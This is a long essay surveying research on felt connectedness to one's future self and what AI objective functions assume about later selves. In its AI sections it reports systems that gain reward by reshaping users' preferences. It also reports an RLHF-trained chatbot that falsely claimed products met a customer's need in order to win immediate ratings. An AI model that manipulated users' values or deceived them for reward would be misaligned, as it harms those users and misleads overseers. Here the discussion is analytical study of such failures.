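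In *Saving for the future self* (2009), Ersner-Hershfield, Wimmer and Knutson looked for the same pattern in the brain by scanning people as they judged whether adjectives described their present self, their future self or somebody else. One region near the front of the brain is more active when people think about themselves than about others, and it was less active for the future self than for the present one. People with a larger gap tended to discount future rewards more steeply a week later, with a correlation of 0.47. *Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Intertemporal Choice* (Mitchell, Schirmer and colleagues, 2011) reports two more scanning studies with similar results.

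Evidence that the brain treats a later self as a stranger can be explained in other ways. In *Brain Activity in Valuation Regions While Thinking About the Future Predicts Individual Discount Rates*, Cooper, Kim and Zauberman found that they could predict people's discounting from their brain activity while they judged how long future intervals felt, a task that didn't require them to think about themselves. The differences between patient and impatient people may therefore have as much to do with how they think about time as with how they think about themselves.

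### Changes in an imagined life

Bartels and Rips (2010), in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, thought that Frederick was wrong to compare different people's answers, since one person may mark a change as 20 points on a 100-point scale and another may mark the same change as eight. They instead compared each person's answers for different periods. Among 39 undergraduates, the typical correlation between the connectedness a student expected to lose over a period and the student's patience over that period was −0.65. A second study of 28 students found correlations between −0.36 and −0.45, both for money and for extra good days at work. When they compared people with each other, as Frederick had, they also found almost no correlation.

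They also reanalysed Frederick's data, comparing how much connectedness each person expected to lose over various delays with how much of its value money kept for them over those delays. The typical correlation was −0.91, but almost any two things that change steadily with time will be strongly correlated. If Frederick had asked people how many of their current colleagues they would still work with at each date, the answers would probably have matched their discounting too. Bartels and Rips recognised this problem, and a follow-up with 53 people, which divided the future into equal seven-year periods, still found a correlation of −0.34. However, it could not separate connectedness from everything else that changes over the years.

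The researchers invented six 20-year-old characters. Each would undergo one large change, such as a religious conversion or a kidnapping, in 10, 20 or 30 years, and smaller changes, such as starting to like rice dishes, at the other two dates. Participants chose as if they were the character, for example between $1,650 in five years and $4,740 in 15. The researchers scored patience from 1 to 4 for money and from 1 to 5 for days, with higher scores for choosing to have more later.

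| What participants were choosing | Participants | Patience over a large change | Patience over a small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 36 | 2.86 | 3.18 |
| Money, with different life events | 52 | 2.96 | 3.11 |
| Extra days off | 42 | 2.53 | 2.74 |
| Extra workdays | 36 | 2.63 | 2.52 |

In the first experiment, participants took the larger, later sum about 62 per cent of the time when a large change came in between, and about 73 per cent when only a small one did. For the second experiment, the researchers picked large changes that would not make the character want money less or be less likely to receive it, such as discovering that he was adopted. The gap shrank to about five percentage points.

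People generally wanted to get extra workdays over with, but slightly less so when a large change was coming, though this difference was not significant by itself. The most interesting result of the five studies is that a large change affected preferences about workdays and days off significantly differently. Participants tended to move benefits to the self before the change and burdens to the self after it. A general desire to have everything sooner would not explain this, because it should have affected work and days off in the same way.

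Brink had suggested another explanation for such choices, that people give more to a self whose character they admire. Bartels and Rips reply that people are more likely to sympathize with a kidnapping victim than to blame them. This seems right, but sympathy would probably also lead people to give the later self more, and they gave it less. A more serious limitation is that the participants divided benefits within somebody else's life, and knew decades in advance about events nobody could foresee in their own.

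### Making people feel less connected

In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Oleg Urminsky tried to change how connected people felt to their later selves. They approached 141 college seniors shortly before graduation. Some read that graduation radically changes a person's core identity, and others read that identity is fixed by the end of adolescence. The students then chose between a $120 gift certificate in a week and a larger one in a year, knowing that one student would win a prize. On average, those who had read about change wanted an extra $67 to wait, and the others wanted an extra $51.

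Reading about change doesn't seem to reduce patience by making people unsure what they will want to buy. In a second study, 118 young adults read similar passages, and half of them could put off choosing the shop until the certificate became usable. This flexibility made them more patient, but reading about change reduced patience by a similar amount in both groups.

In the third study, Bartels and Urminsky asked 97 undergraduates to imagine giving either two or ten reasons why their identities would stay stable over the next year, and to say how easy this would be. Thinking of ten seems harder, and the students asked for ten apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they would change. They valued money in a year at 48 per cent of its present value, compared with 65 per cent in the other group. That is a large difference, given that the task lowered the average connectedness rating only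 from 4.71 to 4.29. Either small differences in felt connectedness greatly affect how people value future money, or the task changed something else as well.

A fourth study repeated the task with 71 adults. The task affected how they valued money a year away (54 per cent against 66), but had no significant effect on how they valued money a month away. Finally, the researchers measured connectedness without trying to change it and contacted 57 students again three weeks later. Students who had felt more connected were more patient (a correlation of 0.29), and the link held after the researchers allowed for impulsiveness and expected changes in taste.

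Later evidence has been mixed. In *To Know and to Care*, Bartels and Urminsky (2015) argued that caring about one's future and being aware of a purchase's cost work together to restrain spending. In 2026, Chandler and Kline Struhl tested this claim with new data. Reminding people what else they could do with the money made them less willing to buy, but the effect did not depend on how connected they felt to their future selves. This result counts against the 2015 account, though it doesn't directly test the gift-certificate experiments.

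In two studies from the doctoral thesis *Me and My Future Self*, Fletcher (2025) led people to expect either change or stability and found no effect on how they imagined future events. In another study, people who felt more connected to their future selves made more patient choices about money only if they saw their socioeconomic status as relatively high. This makes sense if poorer people have urgent needs that leave them little room to act on how they feel about the future.

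Hershfield, Brimhall and Kerbel published a nationally representative survey of Americans in 2025. UCLA Anderson Review took the results to suggest that helping people feel more connected to their later selves would make them more financially secure, but a survey alone can't establish that. The survey found no significant link between feeling connected and being inclined to plan. Overall, the research supports a modest effect of felt connectedness on some choices, mostly among American students and mostly about money.

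### Buddhist monastics and the fear of death

None of these experiments tests what happens when people accept reductionism itself. Parfit and Wolf gave conflicting reports of its effect on them. Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns offer a larger test, because their training teaches them that no lasting self exists and that understanding this should relieve the fear of death.

Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, therefore predicted that monastics would fear death less and be more generous than other people. They asked people in several groups how connected they were to themselves in a week, a year and five years, and how much they feared the destruction of the self. They also asked some of the groups to imagine a single dose of medicine that would give either them an extra six months of life or a stranger anything from a month to more than five years. The last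 column below shows how many would keep the medicine no matter how much longer it would let the stranger live.

| Group | Connectedness (0–100) | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Would always keep the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 57 | 3.27 | 34% |
| American Christians | 79 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 26% |
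| Nonreligious Americans | 79 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31% |

The monastics feared losing the self more than most other groups did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This was the only aspect of death that they feared more. Senior Tibetan scholars had said that a good Buddhist should score about 2.2 on fear of losing the self, and 95 per cent of the monastics said they used the no-self doctrine to cope with death. The samples were fairly large, with 300 monastics answering the questions about fear and 240 answering the one about medicine.

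Nichols and colleagues think the monastics sincerely accept the doctrine but still feel that they are the people who had their past experiences and will have their future ones. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self that argument can remove from an instinctive one that only long meditation can remove. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, so the study doesn't test whether meditation removes the instinctive belief. The study also can't show that the doctrine caused the fear, because monastics differ from American internet users in many other ways.

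The connectedness ratings are also strange. Every monastic gave a zero for five years, and the average over all three periods was 6, so their average for a single week can't have been much above 18. Nobody's character, values and goals change that much in a week. The monastics were probably reporting what they believe about the self, not how many of their psychological traits they expected to keep. The study is therefore a poor test of the connectedness discount, though it gives some reason to doubt that reductionism makes people less attached to themselves.

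Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) found in four studies that people who expected to change more gave more to others. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Someone who expects her ambitions to fade may see less point in keeping money for herself, whether or not she believes in a lasting self.

### Aged faces and simulated older selves

Other researchers have tried to make people care more about their later selves. Hershfield and his colleagues used software to make students look about 68 in photographs, then showed them the result in a virtual-reality mirror. These students put more hypothetical money into a retirement account than students who saw themselves at their present age. In a second experiment, people who saw their own aged face made more patient choices than people who saw a stranger's, so thinking about old age in general doesn't explain the effect. *Increasing Saving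 Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* reports greater patience in all four experiments of this kind.

A photograph edited to make a person look old makes old age easier to picture, which Plato would say corrects a failure of imagination, but it doesn't make the person's memories or ambitions last longer. Hershfield also found that students became more patient after writing about a day in an old man's life from his point of view. That exercise seems to work through sympathy for old people, without requiring the writer to share any memories with the man in the picture.

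In a later experiment, participants moved a slider to divide their pay between spending and retirement. Some saw their aged face, which grew happier as they saved more, while others saw their present face, which grew sadder. The first group saved more, but the researchers had chosen what would make each face smile. A version with neutral faces also increased saving among working adults, so the effect didn't depend on the smiles. The smiling version still shows how easily a designer can attribute opinions to a person's older self.

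Researchers at the MIT Media Lab built Future You, a chatbot that plays its user at the age of 60. Users between 18 and 30 describe their lives and goals, and the system invents memories that link their present to age 60 and shows them an aged photograph. In a 2024 trial with 344 people, users reported feeling less anxious and more connected to their future selves straight after a short conversation, but these reports don't show that anyone went on to save more. *A Novel Smartphone-Based Intervention Aimed at Increasing Future Orientation via the Future Self*, a pilot randomised trial, tested a related idea in a phone app.

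Suppose the 25-year-old tells such a chatbot that she wants to make records with her band. It will probably describe a life in music with pride. It is much less likely to tell her that the band was a waste of her youth, although she expects to think something like that at 65. A character built from her present goals mostly repeats those goals in the voice of an older person. Similarly, the young Russian would have talked to an elderly socialist who thanked him for giving away the land.

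Designers could instead base the character on what real 60-year-olds tend to value and regret. It might then mention gardens and quiet evenings, but those would be other people's preferences, and she would still have to judge whether hers were likely to resemble them. Either way, she does not learn what her later self will want. The chatbot may help her imagine being old and short of money, which bears on her later self's welfare, but it has no special authority on whether she should sign the agreement for the studio.

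### Explaining a discount and justifying it

These studies measure a feeling of connection, not the relation Parfit described. A stranger with the same tastes and ideals as the 25-year-old would be very similar to her but would not remember her life or carry out her intentions. People also seem to distinguish being connected from being similar. Fletcher had new students write postcards to their future selves at graduation. Those who felt more connected to their later selves were more likely to write "we", while those who felt more similar were less likely to. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* suggests that the two feelings can have different effects on whether people do what they intend.

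The difference between feeling connected to a later self and being connected to it matters most for the experiments that changed how people felt. The students who had to imagine giving ten reasons for their stability did not lose any memories, plans or traits by doing so. If they became more impatient because they felt less connected, only the feeling had changed, and on Parfit's own view that gives them no better reason to discount the future. These experiments are the best evidence that the feeling affects people's choices, but they are also evidence that it can mislead them.

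Bartels and Urminsky allow that impatience of this kind could be justified if people's beliefs about their future connectedness are accurate. But a defender of equal concern, such as Brink, could accept that a woman has correctly predicted how much she will change, and that this is why she isn't saving, and still think she is making a mistake. A tendency can be common and have a good explanation without being reasonable. For example, people give more to a victim whose story they can picture vividly, but few would say that a vivid story gives someone a stronger claim to help.

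The experiments make it harder to claim that everyone already accepts equal concern in practice. But they don't show what people would think of their choices after hearing both sides, and even that wouldn't settle who was right. Frederick's result also doesn't count against Parfit's view, because he defended only a permission to care less, which people could have even if nobody used it.

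## What an AI's objective function assumes about later selves

The 25-year-old can save for her old age without putting a number on how much it matters to her, but an AI system that makes such choices for her needs exact numbers. Suppose she uses an assistant that plans her music practice, suggests what to listen to and moves money into her savings. Engineers train systems like this with an *objective function*, a formula that scores each possible course of events, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A formula that covers years of her life has to specify how much each later moment counts, whether her preferences now or her preferences at that moment decide how good it is, and the date after which nothing counts. Engineers may make these choices for convenience, but each choice implies a position in the dispute about later selves.

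### The discount factor

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward at each step. The usual objective is the discounted sum of those rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ again, so a small change in γ makes a great difference over a lifetime. If each step is a day, the weights are:

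| Daily γ | Weight after 1 year | After 10 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 69% | 2.6% | almost 0 |
| 0.9999 | 96% | 69% | 23% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A daily γ of 0.9999 gives the woman at 65 almost the same weight as the toy model of connectedness, which gave her 24 per cent. But the discount from γ depends only on the date, not on how closely she is connected to her later self, so it is pure time preference. Setting γ to 1 gives every date equal weight.

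Engineers have other reasons for keeping γ below 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists treat γ as a fact about a person, her willingness to trade present consumption for future consumption. In reinforcement learning, it is often a setting that the user tunes to keep infinite sums finite and help the calculations settle on one answer. A reward of 1 every day forever adds up to infinity if γ is 1, but to only 100 if γ is 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) adds that discounting makes a machine look for the shortest path, which saves time and energy. These are good reasons to discount the rewards of a robot crossing a warehouse, but they don't justify caring less about a woman's comfort at 65.

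A third justification is more relevant to people. According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), γ can stand for the chance that the process continues for another step. A γ of 0.99 then means a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step. Defenders of equal concern could accept this as an allowance for uncertainty if the number were right. But a daily γ of 0.99 would imply that the user has, on average, about 100 days to live. The nine in ten chance of reaching 65 in the pension example corresponds to a daily γ of about 0.999993. A much lower figure might describe the chance that she will still be using the product, but she would still be alive after she stopped using it.

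Engineers could instead infer the discount rate from the user's behaviour. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, consider systems that act in a person's interests and infer those interests from what she does. The designer must then either assume a discount rate or fit one to her behaviour. They warn that a fitted rate may reflect the method more than her values, since people don't discount at a constant rate. Her behaviour alone also doesn't show her reasons. If she spends her pension money on studio time, she might be impulsive, unsure of living to 65, or only weakly connected to her later self.

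A constant γ at least prevents preferences from reversing merely because time passes, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) treats as the mark of a consistent discount. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) argues that a single γ is too restrictive to describe everyone's preferences, and develops a method that allows other patterns of discounting. The method keeps plans consistent by requiring that the best plan at the start remain the best at every later decision. If the discount belonged to the 25-year-old, this would hold her at 45 to the weights she used at 25. Her plans would be more consistent because her earlier self had authority over her later one.

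### A worked example over three years

Suppose the woman still wants to play music, and her assistant can either leave her values alone or gradually turn her into someone who would rather watch others play. The numbers below show how well each year goes for her, out of ten.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her values alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shift them, judged by her then-current preferences | 5 | 9 | 9 |
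| Shift them, judged by her present preferences | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Once she prefers watching, she is easy to please, and she gives her life a 9. By the standards she holds now, the same life deserves a 2. What the assistant should do depends on the formula:

| Preferences and weights | Leave | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Then-current preferences, equal weights | 15 | 23 |
| Present preferences, equal weights | 15 | 9 |
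| Then-current preferences, weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 | 8.75 | 11.75 |
| Then-current preferences, weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.1 if she is shifted | 8.75 | 7.7 |

With equal weights, the answer depends entirely on whose preferences count. Discounting later years doesn't make the result favor her present preferences. The weights in the third row correspond to a yearly γ of 0.5, which is a very steep discount, and the shift still scores higher. It scores higher for any γ above zero, because when each year is judged by the preferences she has that year, the shift makes no year worse and two years better.

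The last row uses a connectedness discount. Changing what she cares about breaks some of the connections between her and her later self, so the shift itself lowers the weight of the years that follow, and leaving her alone scores higher. The discount can protect her against manipulation, but not reliably. If the later scores were 13 instead of 9, the shift would score higher again, by 8.9 to 8.75. The discount also discourages changes for the better. If the 9s came from the assistant helping her overcome a crippling fear of performing, the same fall in the weights would count against helping her. Brink similarly complained that a connectedness discount gives an addict less reason to recover.

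Defenders of equal concern can reject the total of 23 by denying that approval produced by the assistant itself is a good measure of her welfare. Anyone who treats the 9s as what is good for her faces the Stoic objection, though here the assistant does the adapting for her.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalized this problem, and later work has built on it. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to people's preferences, and most methods assume that those preferences don't change. The paper gives an example much like the promise that the young Russian asked of his wife. A woman tells her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

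A standard model of a decision problem contains the states of the world, the available actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The total reward over H steps is then

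R_θ(step 0) + R_θ(step 1) + … + R_θ(step H − 1),

and the designer has to decide which θ to use at each step. There is no γ in this sum, so all steps up to the horizon H count equally and later ones don't count at all. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each self judges its own moment | Rewards making later selves easy to please |
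| Final reward | The last self judges every moment | Ignores everyone whom the system influenced on the way |
| Initial reward | The first self judges every moment | Can lock in her first values |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each self judges its own moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
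| Myopic reward | The present self judges the next step only | Less capable, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | One chosen self, perhaps an idealised one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self can veto what it thinks worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Real-time reward corresponds to Bykvist's diagonal answer, since the person's attitude to each period counts only while she is living through it. It produced the total of 23 in the three-year example. Carroll and colleagues show that maximizing it can go against the wishes of all of a person's selves at once. In one of their cases, the person would rather be left alone both before and after the system influences him, but after the influence he scores everything higher, giving 25 to being left alone and 20 to further influence. The system earns the most reward by keeping him in that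 state for as long as possible. The calculation assumes that a 20 from one self means more satisfaction than a lower number from another, and uses this comparison to override what both selves want.

Judging outcomes by the first self's preferences avoids this problem but creates others. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. If he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, judging by his initial preferences protects him. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it keeps him one, and pushes him back if he recovers. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he will say he wants to stay as he is.

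A system that obeys the first self can still change a person's values. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that follows his ambition will urge him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it, and every step of his life scores −10 by his new preferences, but the system keeps encouraging him because the first Derek would have approved.

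Carroll and colleagues compare initial reward to Parfit's present-aim theory. The comparison fits only if the system keeps relearning what the person wants. On the present-aim theory, a woman of 65 acts on the aims she has at 65. A system that recorded her aims at 25 and never updated them would still serve those old aims when she was 65. Parfit never suggested that a person's youngest self should govern her later selves.

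Their own proposal, ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable"), permits a policy only if every self the person could become thinks it at least as good as doing nothing. Of these policies, the system must choose one that it cannot improve for any self without making things worse for another. They present the test as a general form of Pettigrew's test for nudges, which says that people should agree both before and after a nudge that it was good for them. ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The possible selves disagree about which career is better, but they all think that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

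In the three-year example, ParetoUD would forbid the shift, because the woman's present self scores it at 9 and inaction at 15. It would also forbid a system from helping a neo-Nazi become tolerant if his present self objected strongly enough. For Bob, it permits only doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either invite bad influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their analysis assumes that the system knows exactly how the person's preferences would change, so better data alone wouldn't solve the problem.

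### How far ahead to plan

A short planning horizon might seem to protect people from systems that would change their preferences. In Bob's case, the first step of influence loses 100 points by his original preferences, and each further step gains 100 by his new ones. Influencing him produces a net gain only if the system plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward when a person has two possible cognitive states and can never return to the first after leaving it. If her average reward per step could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always do best by changing her, because the later gains eventually outweigh any one-off loss. Suppose shifting someone's values loses 10 points now and gains 1 point in each later year. With equal weights, the gains exceed the loss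 after ten years. With a yearly discount factor γ of 0.9, the later gains total only 9 points, so they never do. Weighting all dates equally can therefore increase the incentive to influence someone if the designer also lets each later self judge its own moment.

Shorter horizons also have dangers. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait, while a system with a longer horizon can take the lost trust into account. Carroll and colleagues report that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They find no horizon that is safe in general, because lengthening it makes more kinds of influence possible while revealing some of their costs.

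A system's horizon can also be longer than it looks. Some recommender systems always pick the item with the highest predicted score, but the score may be a prediction of how long the user will stay or whether she will come back. Engineers then collect data on what happened and retrain the system. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same behaviour as full long-term planning. The true horizon is then the longest period that the score's predictions cover.

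### Proposals since 2024

Some apparent changes in values are only noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions over several sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the same question about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the question was hard. Simple AI models made more errors when predicting the answers of the people who changed most. Some participants changed their answers because they considered fewer factors over time, while others seemed to answer more or less at random.

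The sessions spanned at most two weeks, and hardly anyone becomes a different sort of person in that time, so the study is better evidence about how hard preferences are to measure than about later selves. Still, a system that treated every changed answer as a new value would often be responding to tiredness. Keswani and colleagues think that AI should follow people when they change their minds on reflection and ignore arbitrary fluctuations, but that choices alone don't reliably show which has happened.

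Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD will often recommend doing nothing. They think AI systems cannot avoid influencing what people want, so designers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. The system estimates the person's well-being over a whole stretch of her life and tries to increase it under five constraints:

- Her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values should not conflict too much.
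- She should not regret the result too much, judged by the preferences she has at the end.
- The system may change her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a baseline such as leaving her alone.
- It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The condition about regret gives the last self's judgment a lot of weight. In the three-year example it would allow the shift, since the woman ends up giving her life a 9. Whether the scheme protects her present self therefore depends mostly on the limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between her preferences and those she would have had under the baseline, and add up this distance over every step. Oddly, this means a lasting change keeps using up the allowance long after the system has stopped doing anything. If a full-size change counts as 1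 per year, helping her lose a tenth of her fear of performing would use 4 units over forty years, assuming she would otherwise have kept it. Making her hate music completely for three years and then letting her recover would use only 3.

Like the connectedness discount, a limit on distance doesn't depend on whether a change is good. Kanwal and Tran partly recognise this. They say that a baseline of leaving people alone is inadequate when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination, and that designers may need a different one, such as what a human tutor would have done. Their condition on beliefs helps distinguish good changes from bad ones when a change rests on a factual mistake, but it can't settle a conflict between music and a garden. They leave the sizes of the limits open and call their proposal a starting point, so designers still have to make the decisions it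 identifies.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the opposite danger, that an assistant will hold people to what they used to value. In their model, the assistant's picture of its user is a moving average of her values. At each step, her present values get a weight of λ and the old picture gets a weight of 1 − λ. If λ is 0.1, her present values make up 10 per cent of the picture, and those of the last ten steps together make up about 65 per cent. The average discounts her past selves, with distant ones counting for less than recent ones, and gives her future selves no weight.

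The assistant also pulls her towards its picture of her, with a strength α. Meanwhile her circumstances change at a steady rate, and she adapts to them with a strength w. When the process settles down, her values lag behind her circumstances by

(α + λ) / (λw)

steps' worth of change. With the default values in the model (α and λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05), the lag is 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull it would be 20. She might not notice, because the distance between her and the assistant's picture of her doesn't depend on how strongly it pulls. The assistant still seems to understand her, so she goes on using it.

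Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people change. This follows within their model, which assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values and that people do better the closer their values are to it. They say they are making no ethical claim and that resisting social change can be a moral duty. This qualification matters because, if a society becomes more oppressive, the model counts someone whose assistant helps her keep her old values as badly adapted.

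### Ratings given at once and ratings given in hindsight

Much chatbot training relies on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare or rate the system's answers and the system learns to produce answers they would rate highly. Carroll and colleagues classify RLHF in two ways, depending on what counts as a step. If each word or part of a word is a step, the rater judges the whole answer after reading it, so the last self decides. If each full answer is a step, the system optimizes only for the next rating, which makes the objective myopic. They stress that both classifications are approximate. Engineers often combine ratings from many people in many moods, so the result need not match any one person's preferences at any time.

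Either way, the rater usually rates the advice before she knows how it will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if she rates it afterwards. They trained chatbots to advise customers in an online shop and to recommend restaurants and university courses. The chatbot could see all the details of three options, while the customer had to ask. A larger language model played the customers and rated the advice, either immediately or after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the resolution she wanted. The simulation did not depend on what the chatbot had told the customer, so the chatbot could gain nothing by raising false hopes.

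As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the simulated customers became more satisfied but made worse purchases. In one case, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had that resolution, though neither did. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings truthfully said that none of the options did.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. The participants had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The researchers also scored each decision, giving −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

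| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence that a person's immediate rating can poorly predict how she will fare, at least when she can't check what the system tells her.

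The customer's regret about her television is weaker evidence that later selves should have authority over earlier ones, because she still wants an 8K picture and has merely learned that she didn't get it. Liang and colleagues define a user's utility as a discounted sum of rewards under one fixed set of preferences. Hindsight therefore adds information without changing what the user wants, and her later rating deserves more weight because she knows more when she gives it.

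If a person's values have changed along with her knowledge, her rating in hindsight reflects both what she has learned and what she has come to like. The woman whose assistant led her to watch music instead of playing it would give the assistant a high rating after three years, and training on that rating would reward the shift. In the shop, the researchers could check the customer's satisfaction against a requirement she had from the start. But if a person's values have changed, using such a requirement means siding with her earlier self.

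### Recommenders trained on long-term satisfaction

Recommender systems choose the songs, videos or articles that a service shows its users. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) notes that companies commonly train them to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, even though she may use the service for years. Engineers have tried to lengthen the view, but what they mean by "long-term" varies a great deal:

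| System | What it aims to increase | Period |
|---|---|---|
| *RecoMind* | Engagement and satisfaction on a video service | One session |
| *Session-Level Optimization* | Discounted total of user feedback | One session |
| *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* | Length of interaction and total reward | One series of recommendations |
| Spotify's recommender | Strength of listening habits | Months |

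A session is an unbroken period of use, perhaps an evening. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a live test on a video streaming platform in which a system trained on whole sessions significantly increased engagement. Its developers describe this as a step towards long-term optimisation. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compares a system trained on the discounted total for a session with others trained to predict individual choices. The session-based system did slightly worse on standard measures of prediction but best on every estimate of long-term value. Those estimates came from recorded data and a model of how users respond, so the result depends partly on that model.

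*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) reports that its system outperformed all its rivals on two datasets. It measured long-term satisfaction by the length of the interaction and the total reward accumulated during it. Someone who can't stop watching would score very high on the first measure. People tend to leave when they are bored, so length is some evidence of satisfaction, but an evening that a user is glad to have spent can be just as long as one that she regrets the next morning.

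*Impatient Bandits* describes a system at Spotify that covers a much longer period. One model predicts the chance that a listener will briefly try an item if the service recommends it. A second model forecasts "stickiness", the engineers' term for how strong her habit of listening to it will become. The design rests on the hypothesis that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping people form such habits. The second model gives her later selves some influence, since a podcast she tries once and never returns to will count for little.

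A listening habit is a small change in the user, and a recommender trained by reinforcement learning counts a stronger habit as a success, whatever she thought of it beforehand. Carroll and colleagues therefore classify such recommenders under real-time reward, where the reward at each moment is based on what the user does then, with whatever tastes she has by that time. If a woman who wanted to spend her evenings practising becomes a devoted listener, the reward does not take into account whether she is pleased with the change.

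Companies can also train recommenders on retention, which means whether users keep coming back. Retention has an advantage over clicks because a user who feels cheated can leave, and the system then loses all the reward she would have brought. This gives her later self a kind of veto over bad recommendations, but her later self counts only while she stays. Suppose she cancels her subscription after a year because she has joined another band and has no time to listen. Her life may be going better by both her old preferences and her new ones, but the reward stops just as it would if the recommendations had driven her away.

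## What AI assistants are told about a user's long-term interests

Unlike a recommender, a chatbot can ask a user why she cancelled her subscription, and its developers can tell it in ordinary language what to do with the answer. Anthropic published its constitution for the Claude models on 21 January 2026, and OpenAI issued the latest version of its Model Spec, which covers the GPT models, on 29 October 2026. Both companies train their models to follow these documents.

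Anyone who tells a model how to treat a person's future has to say something about how much her later welfare counts and whose wishes decide. Neither company was writing about personal identity, though, and a phrase like "long-term interests" doesn't commit anyone to a theory of it.

### How much later welfare counts

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, ask Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to what she wants at the moment. They note that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and they don't want Claude to do this. It should not flatter people or try to make them dependent on it. Some reliance is fine, and much depends on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. The 25-year-old would probably endorse having Claude build the band's website, but she might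 not endorse having it write her lyrics if she wants to become a songwriter.

OpenAI similarly commits, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), to optimise for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Under an earlier version of the rules, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models were to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The new version is built around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

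These commitments don't require an assistant to give a user's future welfare the same weight as her present welfare. A person who gives her welfare at 65 only 24 per cent of its full weight could agree to all of them, because she still gives it some weight. They rule out a chatbot that considers only whether she enjoys this evening's conversation. But an assistant could advise her either to put her $100 into the pension or to spend it, and truthfully say that it had considered her long-term interests.

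Assistants may be right to let users decide how much weight to give their later welfare. If Parfit is right, the woman can rationally discount her later welfare or decline to, and an assistant that applied its own discount rate would be correcting a choice that isn't a mistake. It would do better to set out what she would have at each age and let her decide how much each counts. Brink would think that this lets some users make a serious error, but he could accept it as a rule for assistants, since a chatbot isn't necessarily entitled to overrule a person who is wrong about her own life.

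### Whose wishes decide

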